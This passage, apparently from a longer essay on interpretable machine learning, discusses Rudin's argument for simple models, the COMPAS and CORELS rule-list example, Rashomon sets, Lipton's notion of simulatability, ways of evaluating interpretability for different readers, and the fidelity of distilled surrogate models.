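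Rudin argues that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on properly prepared data with meaningful features, such as income or previous offences. Craven thought that networks suit some problems better, but Rudin replies that this rarely matters for such data. If a network can exploit a pattern, a simple model may be able to find it too, provided the model is flexible enough to express it.

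She adds that a readable model can end up more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Reading the models helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were sparse ones, with few features. Rudin says she has not found a high-stakes problem that required a black box in all her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. This evidence comes from one researcher's projects, and comparisons across many data sets are a better test of how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a simple model.

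For images, rules about single pixels don't help readers, so Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The networks add up the similarities to choose a species, and she reports that they are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. Because the network uses these comparisons to make its choice, showing them to readers can't misdescribe its computation. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and readers can't see why it matched two patches.

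### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company published it. COMPAS therefore seems to be a black box because it is secret, rather than because it is complicated, as a neural network is.

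The secrecy matters to defendants. Katsikopoulos and Canellas describe the case of Eric Loomis in *Decoding human behavior with big data?* Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges that included attempting to flee a traffic officer. The court received a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk, and he could not inspect or challenge the formula. The court sentenced him to six years in prison and five of extended supervision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, reasoning that his sentence would have been the same without the score.

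Knowing what goes into a score also matters to judges, who are supposed to weigh it together with the current crime. COMPAS ignores how serious that crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The inputs can also be wrong. If clerks independently mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

COMPAS has also had a surrogate, a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica fitted to its scores. ProPublica concluded that the scores depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear model that fits their effects badly may give weight to race to compensate, even if COMPAS never uses it. Her objection doesn't apply to ProPublica's other main finding, that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly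 label black defendants than white defendants as future reoffenders, because that finding compares errors and needs no surrogate. Northpointe, the company that marketed COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a transparent model could do the same job. Rudin was one of the team. They used ProPublica's records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years, as 46% of them did. Their algorithm, CORELS, found this rule list:

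```
If aged 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
Otherwise, if aged 21 to 23 with 2 or 3 previous offences, predict arrest.
Otherwise, if more than 3 previous offences, predict arrest.
Otherwise, predict no arrest.
```

CORELS looks for the rule list $d$ with the lowest value of

$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the share of training cases the list gets wrong and $K$ is the number of rules. This is the same trade-off as in distillation, but with the true answers in place of the teacher's. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases, or about 62 of the 6,217 people in each training set.

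The data had 13 yes-or-no features, from which the researchers built about 122 possible conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". These conditions can form almost 25 billion different ordered lists of five. CORELS avoids checking most of them by using branch and bound, a method that starts with an empty list and adds one rule at a time. Only the first matching rule counts, so later rules can't undo an earlier mistake. Any longer version of the list must therefore score at least the mistakes made so far plus the penalty for the rules so far.

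For example, suppose each rule adds 0.01 to a list's score, and the best list found so far gets 33% of cases wrong with three rules, for a total of 0.36. If the first two rules of another list already get 35% of cases wrong, that list will score at least 0.37 however it continues. CORELS can discard it, along with every other list that begins with those two rules.

Several other shortcuts reduce the search further:

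- A rule that correctly classifies less than a share $\lambda$ of the cases costs more than it saves, so CORELS drops any list that contains one.
- The same conditions in a different order leave the same people for later rules, so CORELS keeps only the best order. With 100 conditions and up to five rules, this cuts the maximum number of lists to check from 9.1 billion to 390 million.
- If people with identical features have different outcomes, every list must get some of them wrong. CORELS can count these errors before it has chosen the remaining rules.

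When no candidates remain, the best list found is provably optimal. According to Rudin, the search took less than a minute on the Broward County data. The proof covers only rule lists built from these conditions and only their score on the training data, so it doesn't guarantee good predictions for new people.

Angelino and colleagues tested their rule lists separately on people left out of training. They report that the lists were about as accurate as COMPAS and as accurate as complex methods such as random forests. Rudin adds that the three-rule list has about the same rate of false alarms as COMPAS and about the same rate of missed arrests. None of these models predicts rearrest very well. Vidal and colleagues' random forests reached only 66% accuracy on COMPAS data, and predicting "no arrest" for everyone in the Broward County records would be right 54% of the time.

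The match with random forests is better evidence for Rudin's position than the match with COMPAS, because COMPAS was never a complex learned model. Readers can also see that the list predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no previous offences, so a defendant or judge can object at once. Angelino and colleagues warn against using such lists to make policy, because the rules don't describe causes or account for the different consequences of false alarms and missed arrests.

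### Why a good simple model may exist

Rudin offers a general reason to expect simple models to be accurate, so the success of three rules in Broward County may not be luck. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Rudin argues that if the collection of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one.

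Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the argument precise. They define the Rashomon set as

$$\hat{R}_{set}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the models under consideration, $\hat{L}$ is a model's average loss (its penalty for mistakes) on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest loss, and $\theta$ is a tolerance. If the loss is the share of cases a model gets wrong, the best model gets 10% wrong, and $\theta$ is 0.01, then the set contains every model that gets at most 11% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models that belong to the set.

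A hypothetical example shows why the ratio might matter. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, and 526 of the 100,000 are picked at random to be the "simple" ones, the chance that none of the 526 is good is only about 0.5%. If 0.1% of the models were good, it would take 5,156 simple ones to make the chance that low. But real simple models aren't a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. A problem could have millions of good models that are all complicated.

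Their main theorem therefore replaces chance with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model within some small distance $\delta$ of it, and the loss must be smooth, so that moving from one model to another at distance $\delta$ changes the loss by at most $c\delta$, for some constant $c$. For a complex model $f_2$ and its simple neighbour $f_1$, this gives

$$\hat{L}(f_1) \le \hat{L}(f_2) + c\delta$$

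Suppose $\theta$ is 0.03 and $c\delta$ is 0.01. Any complex model whose loss is within 0.02 of the best then has a simple neighbour whose loss is within 0.03 of the best, so the neighbour is in the Rashomon set. A larger set has room for a greater number of complex models that are far apart, each with its own simple neighbour, so it contains a greater number of simple models.

Applying these conditions to the best complex model alone is enough to guarantee one good simple model, however small the Rashomon set is. A large set only adds more good simple models. The argument therefore depends on whether simple models lie close to the good complex ones, and Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

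*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb for deciding whether to look for a simple model. If several different kinds of algorithm, such as random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, perform about equally well on the data, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. Running these algorithms takes much less computation than searching for an optimal rule list without knowing whether a good one exists.

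Semenova and colleagues also studied 52 public data sets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In all 52, as complexity increased, the best model's training error fell at first and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank. This is encouraging for small trees, but it compares them only with larger trees, not with neural networks.

The argument has since become common in the field. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* uses it to shift attention from finding the most accurate model to choosing among the accurate ones. But the argument gives no reason to think that the simple model agrees with any particular teacher. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of yes-or-no cases. A simple model from the Rashomon set may be a good replacement for the bank's network, but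 it doesn't explain the network.

### When a teacher is still useful

Some people, including defendants like Loomis, journalists, regulators and outside auditors, need to understand a model they can't replace. Rudin's point that a good simple model makes the teacher unnecessary doesn't help them, because the teacher's owner decides whether to keep it. The three-rule list might have predicted Loomis's future as well as COMPAS did, but he couldn't have used it to learn how COMPAS scored him.

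Outsiders have a good reason to build a surrogate, but her objections to surrogates still apply in full. Outsiders may not even be able to query a secret model, and then they have to work from whatever scores they can obtain, as ProPublica did.

Rudin suggests that the law could forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Either rule would force organisations to look for a simple model before they deploy a complex one. People like Loomis would still need some explanation of the systems already in use until organisations replaced them.

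A shortage of labelled data is a different difficulty, and it counts against training the simple model directly. In one of Semenova and colleagues' theorems, the lowest training error among the simple models can fall below the true error of the best complex model by as much as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}_1| + \log(2/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{F}_1|$ is the number of simple models, $n$ is the number of training cases and $\varepsilon$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With a million simple models and a risk of 5%, this comes to 18 percentage points for 270 cases, about as many heart patients as TREPAN had, and 1.8 points for 27,000. With so few patients, a simple model can look excellent by luck.

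A teacher can help by labelling invented patients, as it did for TREPAN. But if it learned from the same 270 patients, its labels include its mistakes, and the student benefits only if the network's inductive bias suits the problem better than the tree learner's, as it seems to have in Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease test. The case for a teacher is stronger when it learned from far more data than the engineer has, as when a hospital shares its model but not its patient records, though neither advantage makes a surrogate more faithful.

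Rudin's objections to surrogates don't apply to a distilled model that replaces the original, such as Frosst and Hinton's tree, because there is no second model to check once the replacement is in use. The replacement is an interpretable model in her sense, so the only remaining disagreement is about how to train it.

Distillation may be easier for some organisations. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take a lot of computation and expert knowledge to build, and that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. She thinks the effort is worth it for high-stakes decisions, where a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

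Whether a teacher helps depends partly on how well the student would do without it. A teacher may help a greedy learner such as C4.5 simply by making up for its poor search. It is less able to help CORELS in this way, because CORELS already finds a rule list with the best possible score on the training data, given the conditions it can use. A teacher could still help by guiding the student towards a list that does better on new cases.

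## The case that simplicity depends on the reader

Rudin and supporters of distillation disagree about how to obtain a small tree or rule list, but both mostly assume that people will understand one. The third view is that whether a model is simple depends on the reader and the task. A tree that a biologist finds easy may mean nothing to a loan applicant.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton supplied much of the vocabulary for this view. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he complained that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and that researchers used it to mean several different things. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), he asked whether a linear model is interpretable. It is in the sense that it is simple, but its weights don't show what in the world causes the outcome, so they are of little use to a reader who wants to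 know that. People, he argued, can explain their actions by referring to how the world works, even though nobody can inspect the process in their heads.

### Simulatability

Lipton suggests that, in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate the whole of it at once, a property he calls simulatability. In practice, someone with the inputs and the model's parameters should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a "reasonable" time.

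The bank's three-question tree passes this test for almost anyone. Hinton and colleagues' speech network has 85 million parameters, and at one multiplication per second, without sleep, a person would need about 2.7 years to work through a single prediction, so it fails for every reader. Between these extremes, the result depends on the reader's skill and patience, so a small model isn't guaranteed to be understandable to a given reader. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but he adds that human minds are limited enough for the disagreement to span only several orders of magnitude.

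Knowing the type of model helps even less in judging whether a reader can follow it. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise warns that a person could not work out a decision by thought alone if the model had very many rules, even if each rule were simple. Researchers often respond by limiting the model's size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

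Capping a tree's depth helps someone following a single prediction more than someone checking the whole tree. Lipton points out that the total size of a tree can grow much faster than the work needed for one prediction, so he suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on total size and the other on the work per prediction. A tree of yes-or-no questions eight deep can contain 255 questions, but an applicant answers at most eight of them. An auditor who wants to check every question has about 32 times as much to read.

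Lipton also describes a weaker kind of transparency, decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A linear model seems to have this property because each weight belongs to one input, but he warns that the weights can change when engineers add or remove other inputs. For example, a model may link vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs include which patients are old, very young or have weak immune systems. A reader who treats the weight as the vaccine's effect could wrongly conclude that the vaccine raises the risk of flu.

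### Two small trees compared

The soft decision tree and TREPAN's tree show how much the choice of measure of simplicity matters. Frosst and Hinton explain a decision by the filters on one path through their tree, and each filter has 784 weights, one for each pixel in a 28-by-28 MNIST image. Craven and Shavlik counted the conditions in their trees as symbols.

| | Questions | Weights or symbols |
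|---|---|---|
| Soft tree of depth 8, one path | 8 | 6,272 |
| Soft tree of depth 8, all inner nodes | 255 | 199,920 |
| TREPAN's protein-coding tree | 10 | 36 |

By these counts, TREPAN's tree is far simpler. Someone with a pencil could follow it in a few minutes, whereas the 6,272 multiplications on the soft tree's path would take almost nine hours at five seconds each. Skipping the blank pixels would save some of that time, but the path alone may not be enough to find the answer. The soft tree answers with its most probable leaf, and taking the likelier branch at every node doesn't always lead there. Suppose a small soft tree sends an image right at the first node with probability 0.6, and the next node on that side divides it evenly between two leaves, giving each a probability of 0.3. If the node on the left sends the image to one of its leaves with probability 0.9, that leaf has a probability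 of 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, and is the most probable. A person who has to find the answer from scratch may therefore need filters that are not on the path.

The counts leave out what the reader already knows. TREPAN's symbols stand for conditions on features of a DNA sequence. A loan officer given the values of those features could follow the tree to the correct output and still not know why such a sequence should code for a protein. The tree is simulatable for her but not decomposable. A biologist who knows the features could also compare each condition with what she knows about genes.

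Almost every reader of the soft tree can recognise digits and look at a filter as a picture instead of reading 784 numbers. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and note that a person's experience affects how they group information into them. If each filter is one chunk, the path has eight chunks instead of 6,272. That count is fair for a reader who wants a rough idea of what each node responds to, but it is misleading for one who has to predict what the tree will do with an untidy 3, because she can't add up 784 products by looking at a picture.

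### Counting parts and testing people

Structural measures of simplicity count parts of the model, such as nodes, symbols, levels, features or parameters, while behavioural measures test what people can do with it.

Structural measures are popular because they take almost no effort to compute, and two researchers who apply the same measure to the same tree get the same number. Computers can also use them while searching for a model. CORELS, for example, may have to consider millions of rule lists, too many for people to judge one by one. But a structural measure is hard to apply across different kinds of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how anyone would compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, which are typical examples that the model compares new cases with. A prototype can contain much more information than a feature, so counting each as one unit makes little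 sense.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two behavioural tests that suit a distilled model well. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would change it.

In the bank's tree, anyone who has missed a payment in the past year needs savings above 5,000. An applicant who missed a payment last month, has savings of 3,000 and earns 50,000 would be refused, but readers who assume that a high income always helps will predict the wrong outcome. The useful answer to the counterfactual question is that she needs savings above 5,000. A pay rise would change nothing, because the tree doesn't use income in this branch. Researchers can also time the answers, since an explanation that takes an hour to use is no help in an emergency.

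*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability. Its survey asked multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. To measure decomposability, it asked how the formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. Other researchers ask people to estimate a model's numerical output and record how far off they are. Multiple-choice scores and estimation errors aren't interchangeable, because a person may be able to choose the right answer from a short list without being able to produce it.

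People can also do well on a behavioural test when the explanation hasn't helped them. Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree classifies 96.76% of the test digits correctly, so a person who ignored the tree and read every digit correctly would predict its answer 96.76% of the time. To find out whether the tree's filters help, researchers would need a comparison group that doesn't see them, or a test consisting mostly of digits that the tree gets wrong.

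In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue that interpretability is a latent property, which researchers can't measure directly and can only infer from its effects. Researchers can change factors such as the number of features, the visibility of the weights or the design of the screen, then measure how well people predict the model's output, whether they follow its advice and whether they notice its mistakes. The same change may improve one of these outcomes and worsen another, which a single score for interpretability could hide. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of users should define what counts as interpretable, not the intuition of the people who build the model.

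Doshi-Velez and Kim do not reject structural measures. They distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation gives real users their real task, for example doctors making diagnoses. This is the most direct test and the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how much explanations from other people help.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without special training, a simplified task such as forward simulation.
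- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a structural measure and no people. It is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the measure, or the kind of model, is a good guide.

They add that researchers should claim only what their type of evaluation supports. By that standard, Craven and Shavlik's counts show that TREPAN's trees have few nodes, but not that people understand them.

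Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest how to find trustworthy measures. Researchers would fill in a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One entry might record how well a decision tree less than four questions deep helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Researchers could then use statistical methods to find the properties that make an explanation work for certain tasks, and to predict which method would suit a new task. The plan would take a lot of work, as they admit, because each entry needs its own study. It is still the most practical way to reduce the need to test people, since a measure that has passed such tests could guide the search for a student model without further experiments.

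### What different readers need

Lipton observed that machine-learning researchers often spoke of doctors who wouldn't accept an unexplained prediction, but that few had asked doctors what they wanted. *Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) partly fills this gap, drawing on more than 100 projects with governments and non-profit organisations, and on discussions with officials, social workers and members of the public. One example is a system that predicts which police officers are likely to be involved in misconduct or an unjustified use of force, so that the department can offer counselling or change their duties.

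The developers of such a system need to find errors. Investigators often decide long after an incident that it was unjustified. If the training records include a code that reflects this decision, the model can appear accurate in tests because it uses information that won't be available in practice. A developer who sees that the model relies on the code will recognise the problem, even if the code means nothing to anyone else. Removing technical features to simplify the explanation could hide the problem from her.

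A senior officer who has to approve or audit the system wants to know which factors raise the risk score in general. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that he could understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not "positive first principal component of the arrest code", a statistical summary of several variables. A structural measure of simplicity would count each as one feature.

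People who act on predictions have to decide when to overrule them. Amarasinghe and colleagues imagine a city where 5% of homes contain lead hazards and a model whose warnings are right 30% of the time. That is six times better than inspecting homes at random, but most of the warnings are still false alarms, so inspectors need an explanation that helps them recognise doubtful ones. A doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction about a patient may have only minutes at the bedside, which favours a short explanation. But Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they already know. The smallest decision tree might omit a symptom that cardiologists expect to see, which would make them less willing to rely on it.

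A rejected applicant wants to know whether the bank used correct facts and what she could do to get a different answer, which researchers call recourse. The advice has to be feasible, so it can include reducing her debt but can't require her to be younger. She also needs a way to dispute the decision. Lipton writes that an explanation can support this only if it makes claims that someone could show to be false, and the decision can change when they do.

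The table applies these needs to medicine and lending, with a behavioural test for each reader:

| Reader | Main question | Useful explanation | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the model learned something wrong? | All the rules, including technical features | Can she find a deliberately planted error? |
| Doctor | Should I act on this prediction? | Reasons in medical terms, short enough to use | Does she make better decisions with it? |
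| Regulator | How does the model treat people in general? | The overall pattern, in plain terms | Can he find a discriminatory rule? |
| Rejected applicant | Are the facts right, and what can I change? | Her own case, with feasible changes | Can she spot a false entry and name a change that works? |

European law also treats some of these readers separately. Article 13 of the 2024 EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, limitations and known risks. Article 86 covers people affected by decisions that deployers base on high-risk systems. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, a person who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask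 the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

If the bank bought its network from a software company, the company would owe the bank information under Article 13, and the bank would owe the rejected applicant an explanation under Article 86. A path through a surrogate tree might form part of that explanation, but the applicant could also ask what role the network played alongside the bank's staff. Neither article requires a simple model. Article 86 covers only certain listed uses, such as credit scoring, and generally excludes AI in medical devices, which the Act treats as high-risk under a different provision. A hospital may therefore be entitled to information that helps its doctors interpret a diagnostic system, while the patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

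Article 13 does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement may not cover Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter that was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the right in Article 86 exists only for high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that it has no effect until the rules for those systems apply.

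### Fitting the student to the reader

If readers need different things, an engineer can distil the same teacher into different students. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) does this with two-level decision sets. The outer conditions divide people into groups, and the inner rules approximate what the black box does within each group. Users can choose the features that define the groups. A bank manager who is interested in different kinds of employment might get this set:

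```
Self-employed:
   income above 30,000: approve
   income up to 30,000: refuse
Employed:
   no missed payments: approve
   any missed payments: refuse
```

A regulator who suspects that the network treats young people unfairly could ask for groups based on age:

```
Under 25:
   savings above 10,000: approve
   savings up to 10,000: refuse
25 or over:
   savings above 3,000: approve
   savings up to 3,000: refuse
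```

The regulator can see at once that younger applicants need more savings, which the manager's version doesn't show. Single rules are also easier to read in a decision set than in a rule list. In the Broward County list, "predict no arrest" applies only to people who match none of the three rules above it, so readers have to keep all three in mind. In a decision set, each rule states its own conditions, so a self-employed applicant can ignore the rules for employees. A structural measure that only counts conditions wouldn't reflect this advantage.

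Sometimes the features themselves are the obstacle. Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptDistil*, wanted to explain fraud warnings to the analysts who review them. Lists of how much each feature contributed may suit a data scientist, they argue, but most doctors and fraud analysts find them hard to grasp. Their student therefore first estimates which of several familiar concepts are present in a transaction, and then combines these estimates to imitate the teacher's fraud score:

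$$\hat{y}_{KD} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i \, \hat{y}_E^{(i)}$$

Here $\hat{y}_E^{(i)}$ is the estimated probability that concept $i$ is present, $\alpha_i$ is its weight, and $K$ is the number of concepts. The weights add up to 1. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.9 to "delivery address doesn't match", which has a weight of 0.7, and 0.2 to "unusual purchase", which has a weight of 0.3. The imitated score is 0.63 + 0.06, or 0.69, and the analyst can see that nearly all of it comes from the address mismatch.

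Training has to balance two goals:

$$L = \lambda L_{KD} + (1-\lambda) L_E$$

$L_{KD}$ penalises differences from the teacher's score, and $L_E$ penalises mistakes about the concepts. A higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to matching the teacher. Fraud analysts labelled the concepts in a small sample of transactions from an online retailer. Labelling 460,000 training transactions by hand would have taken too long, so Bento and colleagues trained other models on the analysts' labels and used those models to label the rest.

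Bento and colleagues tried the method on two teachers, a neural network and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. A student without concepts differed from the teacher's score by an average of 0.016 for the network and 0.067 for LightGBM, on a scale from 0 to 1. With concepts, the differences rose to 0.029 and 0.086. The students were also slightly worse at recognising the concepts than a model trained only for that purpose. Given one transaction with a concept and one without, the specialised model ranked them correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 77% and 76% for the students and 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained the concept part first and left it unchanged, it still ranked 78% correctly, but the differences from the teachers grew to 0.053 and 0.119.

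Adding concepts does little harm by these measures, but the concepts are not very reliable. Even the specialised model ranks more than one pair in five the wrong way round, so analysts would sometimes read that a transaction has a feature it lacks. They also cannot see why the student detected a concept or gave it a particular weight, because neural networks do both, and the weights change from one transaction to the next. The evaluation measured how well the student matched the teacher and the analysts' labels, but not whether analysts make better decisions with the explanations, which matters most if simplicity depends on the reader.

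Dubey, Yang and Hattab (2024), in *AI Readiness in Healthcare through Storytelling XAI*, try to serve two audiences with one distilled model. They train three teacher models on chest X-rays, one to detect abnormalities, one to outline the lungs and one to write a report. They distil all three into a shallower student network that performs all the tasks. Health professionals get a written report to support the finding, and machine-learning specialists get technical aids such as maps of the parts of the image that influenced the output.

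Written explanations are easy to read, but they can leave out or invent reasons. Dubey and colleagues prepared the training reports by having a language model summarise the originals. In the example they print, the summary leaves out a moderate hiatal hernia and overinflated lungs. Someone who wanted a short text might prefer the summary, but a doctor would want to know about the hernia. The report is also a separate output of the student, so it can describe the X-ray correctly without giving the reason the student detected an abnormality. Lipton had already warned that systems that learn to imitate human explanations may produce plausible ones that don't describe how the system decided.

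### Several explanations of one decision

If the bank gives different explanations to different people, those explanations may contradict each other. For example, the manager's decision set predicts that the network will approve an employee aged 23 with no missed payments and savings of 2,000, while the regulator's predicts that it will refuse her. Each set may match the network in most cases, but one of them must be wrong about her. The bank could then, even unintentionally, give the regulator and the applicant conflicting accounts of the same decision.

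Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking and why. A car may be red because it reflects light of certain wavelengths, because somebody painted it red, or because the dealer had no other colour. These can all be true, but they answer different questions. For Besold and Uckelman, a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the question, enables the person to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. "The algorithm said no" may be a reason for refusing a loan, but it gives the applicant no insight into the decision. They add that decision trees distilled from networks often remain too technical for people without a fair amount of expertise.

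Their argument shows that different explanations don't have to conflict, but it doesn't remove the objection. The answers about the car are compatible, whereas the two decision sets give opposite answers about the same applicant. Besold and Uckelman explicitly allow several explanations without an account of how they fit together. That is reasonable for everyday questions, but a regulator needs to know that the bank's explanations describe the same network.

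The bank can avoid contradictions by deriving all its explanations from one student, giving the regulator the whole tree and the applicant her own path through it. It should not shorten the applicant's version by cutting off the lower branches. If a branch contains 90 approvals and 10 refusals, a cut there leaves a leaf labelled "approve", and ten rejected applicants would receive explanations that end in approval. It is safer to keep the whole path and put its conditions in plainer words. If the bank needs separate students, it can withhold any explanation that disagrees with the network's decision, as it could with a single surrogate.

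These checks only compare answers, so the bank can still choose which reasons to mention. Lipton warns that people who optimise explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce misleading ones. His example is college admissions, where officials have credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality", words that often disguised discrimination. A bank that tested explanations only by asking applicants whether they were satisfied could end up choosing the most soothing explanation. It could make this less likely by testing whether applicants can find a false entry in their records or name a change that would reverse the decision.

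## Whether a simple student describes its teacher faithfully

Researchers usually test a student by comparing its answers with the teacher's. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that do so. But readers can't tell from a fidelity of 90% or 95% which cases the student gets wrong, or whether it gives the right reasons in the others.

### Cases where student and teacher disagree

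On the promoter problem, Craven and Shavlik's network was 90.6% accurate and TREPAN's tree was 87.6% accurate, but the tree matched the network on only 85.7% of the test cases. These three figures are enough to work out how often each model was right when the other was wrong. A stretch of DNA either is a promoter or isn't, so whenever the two models disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagreed on 14.3% of cases. If the network alone was right on a share $n$ of all cases and the tree alone on a share $t$, then

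$$n + t = 14.3\%, \qquad n - t = 90.6\% - 87.6\% = 3.0\%$$

The second equation holds because the cases that both models get right add equally to both accuracies. Solving the equations gives 8.65% for the network and 5.65% for the tree, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 81.95% | 8.65% |
| Network wrong | 5.65% | 3.75% |

The data set had only 468 sequences, so the 14.3% stands for about 67 of them and the split is rough.

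If the bank's network and tree had these figures, then for about one applicant in seven the tree would explain a decision that the network didn't make. A refused applicant in this group could follow her path through the tree and arrive at "approve". She might conclude that the network had made a mistake, but the network would be right about 60% of the time in this group. If the bank withheld the tree's explanation, she would have no explanation at all.

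Disagreement is still a useful warning that the network may be wrong. The network is wrong in about 40% of cases where the tree disagrees with it, and in about 4% of cases where the tree agrees. If the bank's staff reviewed every application on which the models differed, they would look at 14.3% of applications and see 60% of the network's mistakes.

An overall fidelity figure can also hide a group of people for whom the student is always wrong. If the network refuses 5% of applicants, a student that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95% but can't explain a single refusal. For unbalanced data like this, *Unifying VXAI* describes calculating fidelity separately for each class, which would give this student 100% on approvals and 0% on refusals.

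### What a close match can miss

Any advantage in accuracy that a network has over its student must come from the cases where they disagree. A student can therefore match the network closely and still lack whatever made the network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied this with networks that predict a number instead of a class. The paper introduces a linearity score, which measures how well a linear model can imitate a network:

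$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

Here $f$ is the network and $g$ is the linear model that imitates it best. The fraction is their average squared difference divided by the variance of the network's predictions. A score of 1 means $g$ copies the network perfectly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than always giving the network's average prediction. The same formula gives $R^2$, a standard measure of how well a model predicts, if the true values replace the network's predictions.

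The first test used an artificial curve, $x \sin(x)$ with random noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. The network learned it well, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The curve is symmetrical around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat, and the linearity score was −0.01. Here the low score correctly indicates that the surrogate is useless.

The second test used data on medical insurance costs. The linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate imitated the network closely. But it predicted the true costs with an $R^2$ of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the true costs.

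The surrogate did worse than the network because it missed a small part of the network's behaviour, including the nonlinear patterns that gave the network its advantage. It did worse than the other linear model because it also copied the network's mistakes. The surrogate is the best linear fit to the network's predictions, and the other model is the best linear fit to the true costs, so the two would be nearly identical if the network's errors had no linear pattern. If all the figures refer to the same cases, a linear model could have corrected roughly 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained. That would be unusual for a well-trained network, so the gap between the two linear models may be much smaller for other networks.

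In the third test, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on that range and on the bottom and top 10%. The linearity score was 0.29 at the bottom and about 0.65 in the middle and at the top. In the middle, the surrogate's typical error was 0.20 higher than the network's. At the top it was 0.09 lower, because the network's error had risen from 0.52 to 0.93. The surrogate matched the network equally well in the middle and at the top, so its fidelity did not reveal that the network had become much less accurate.

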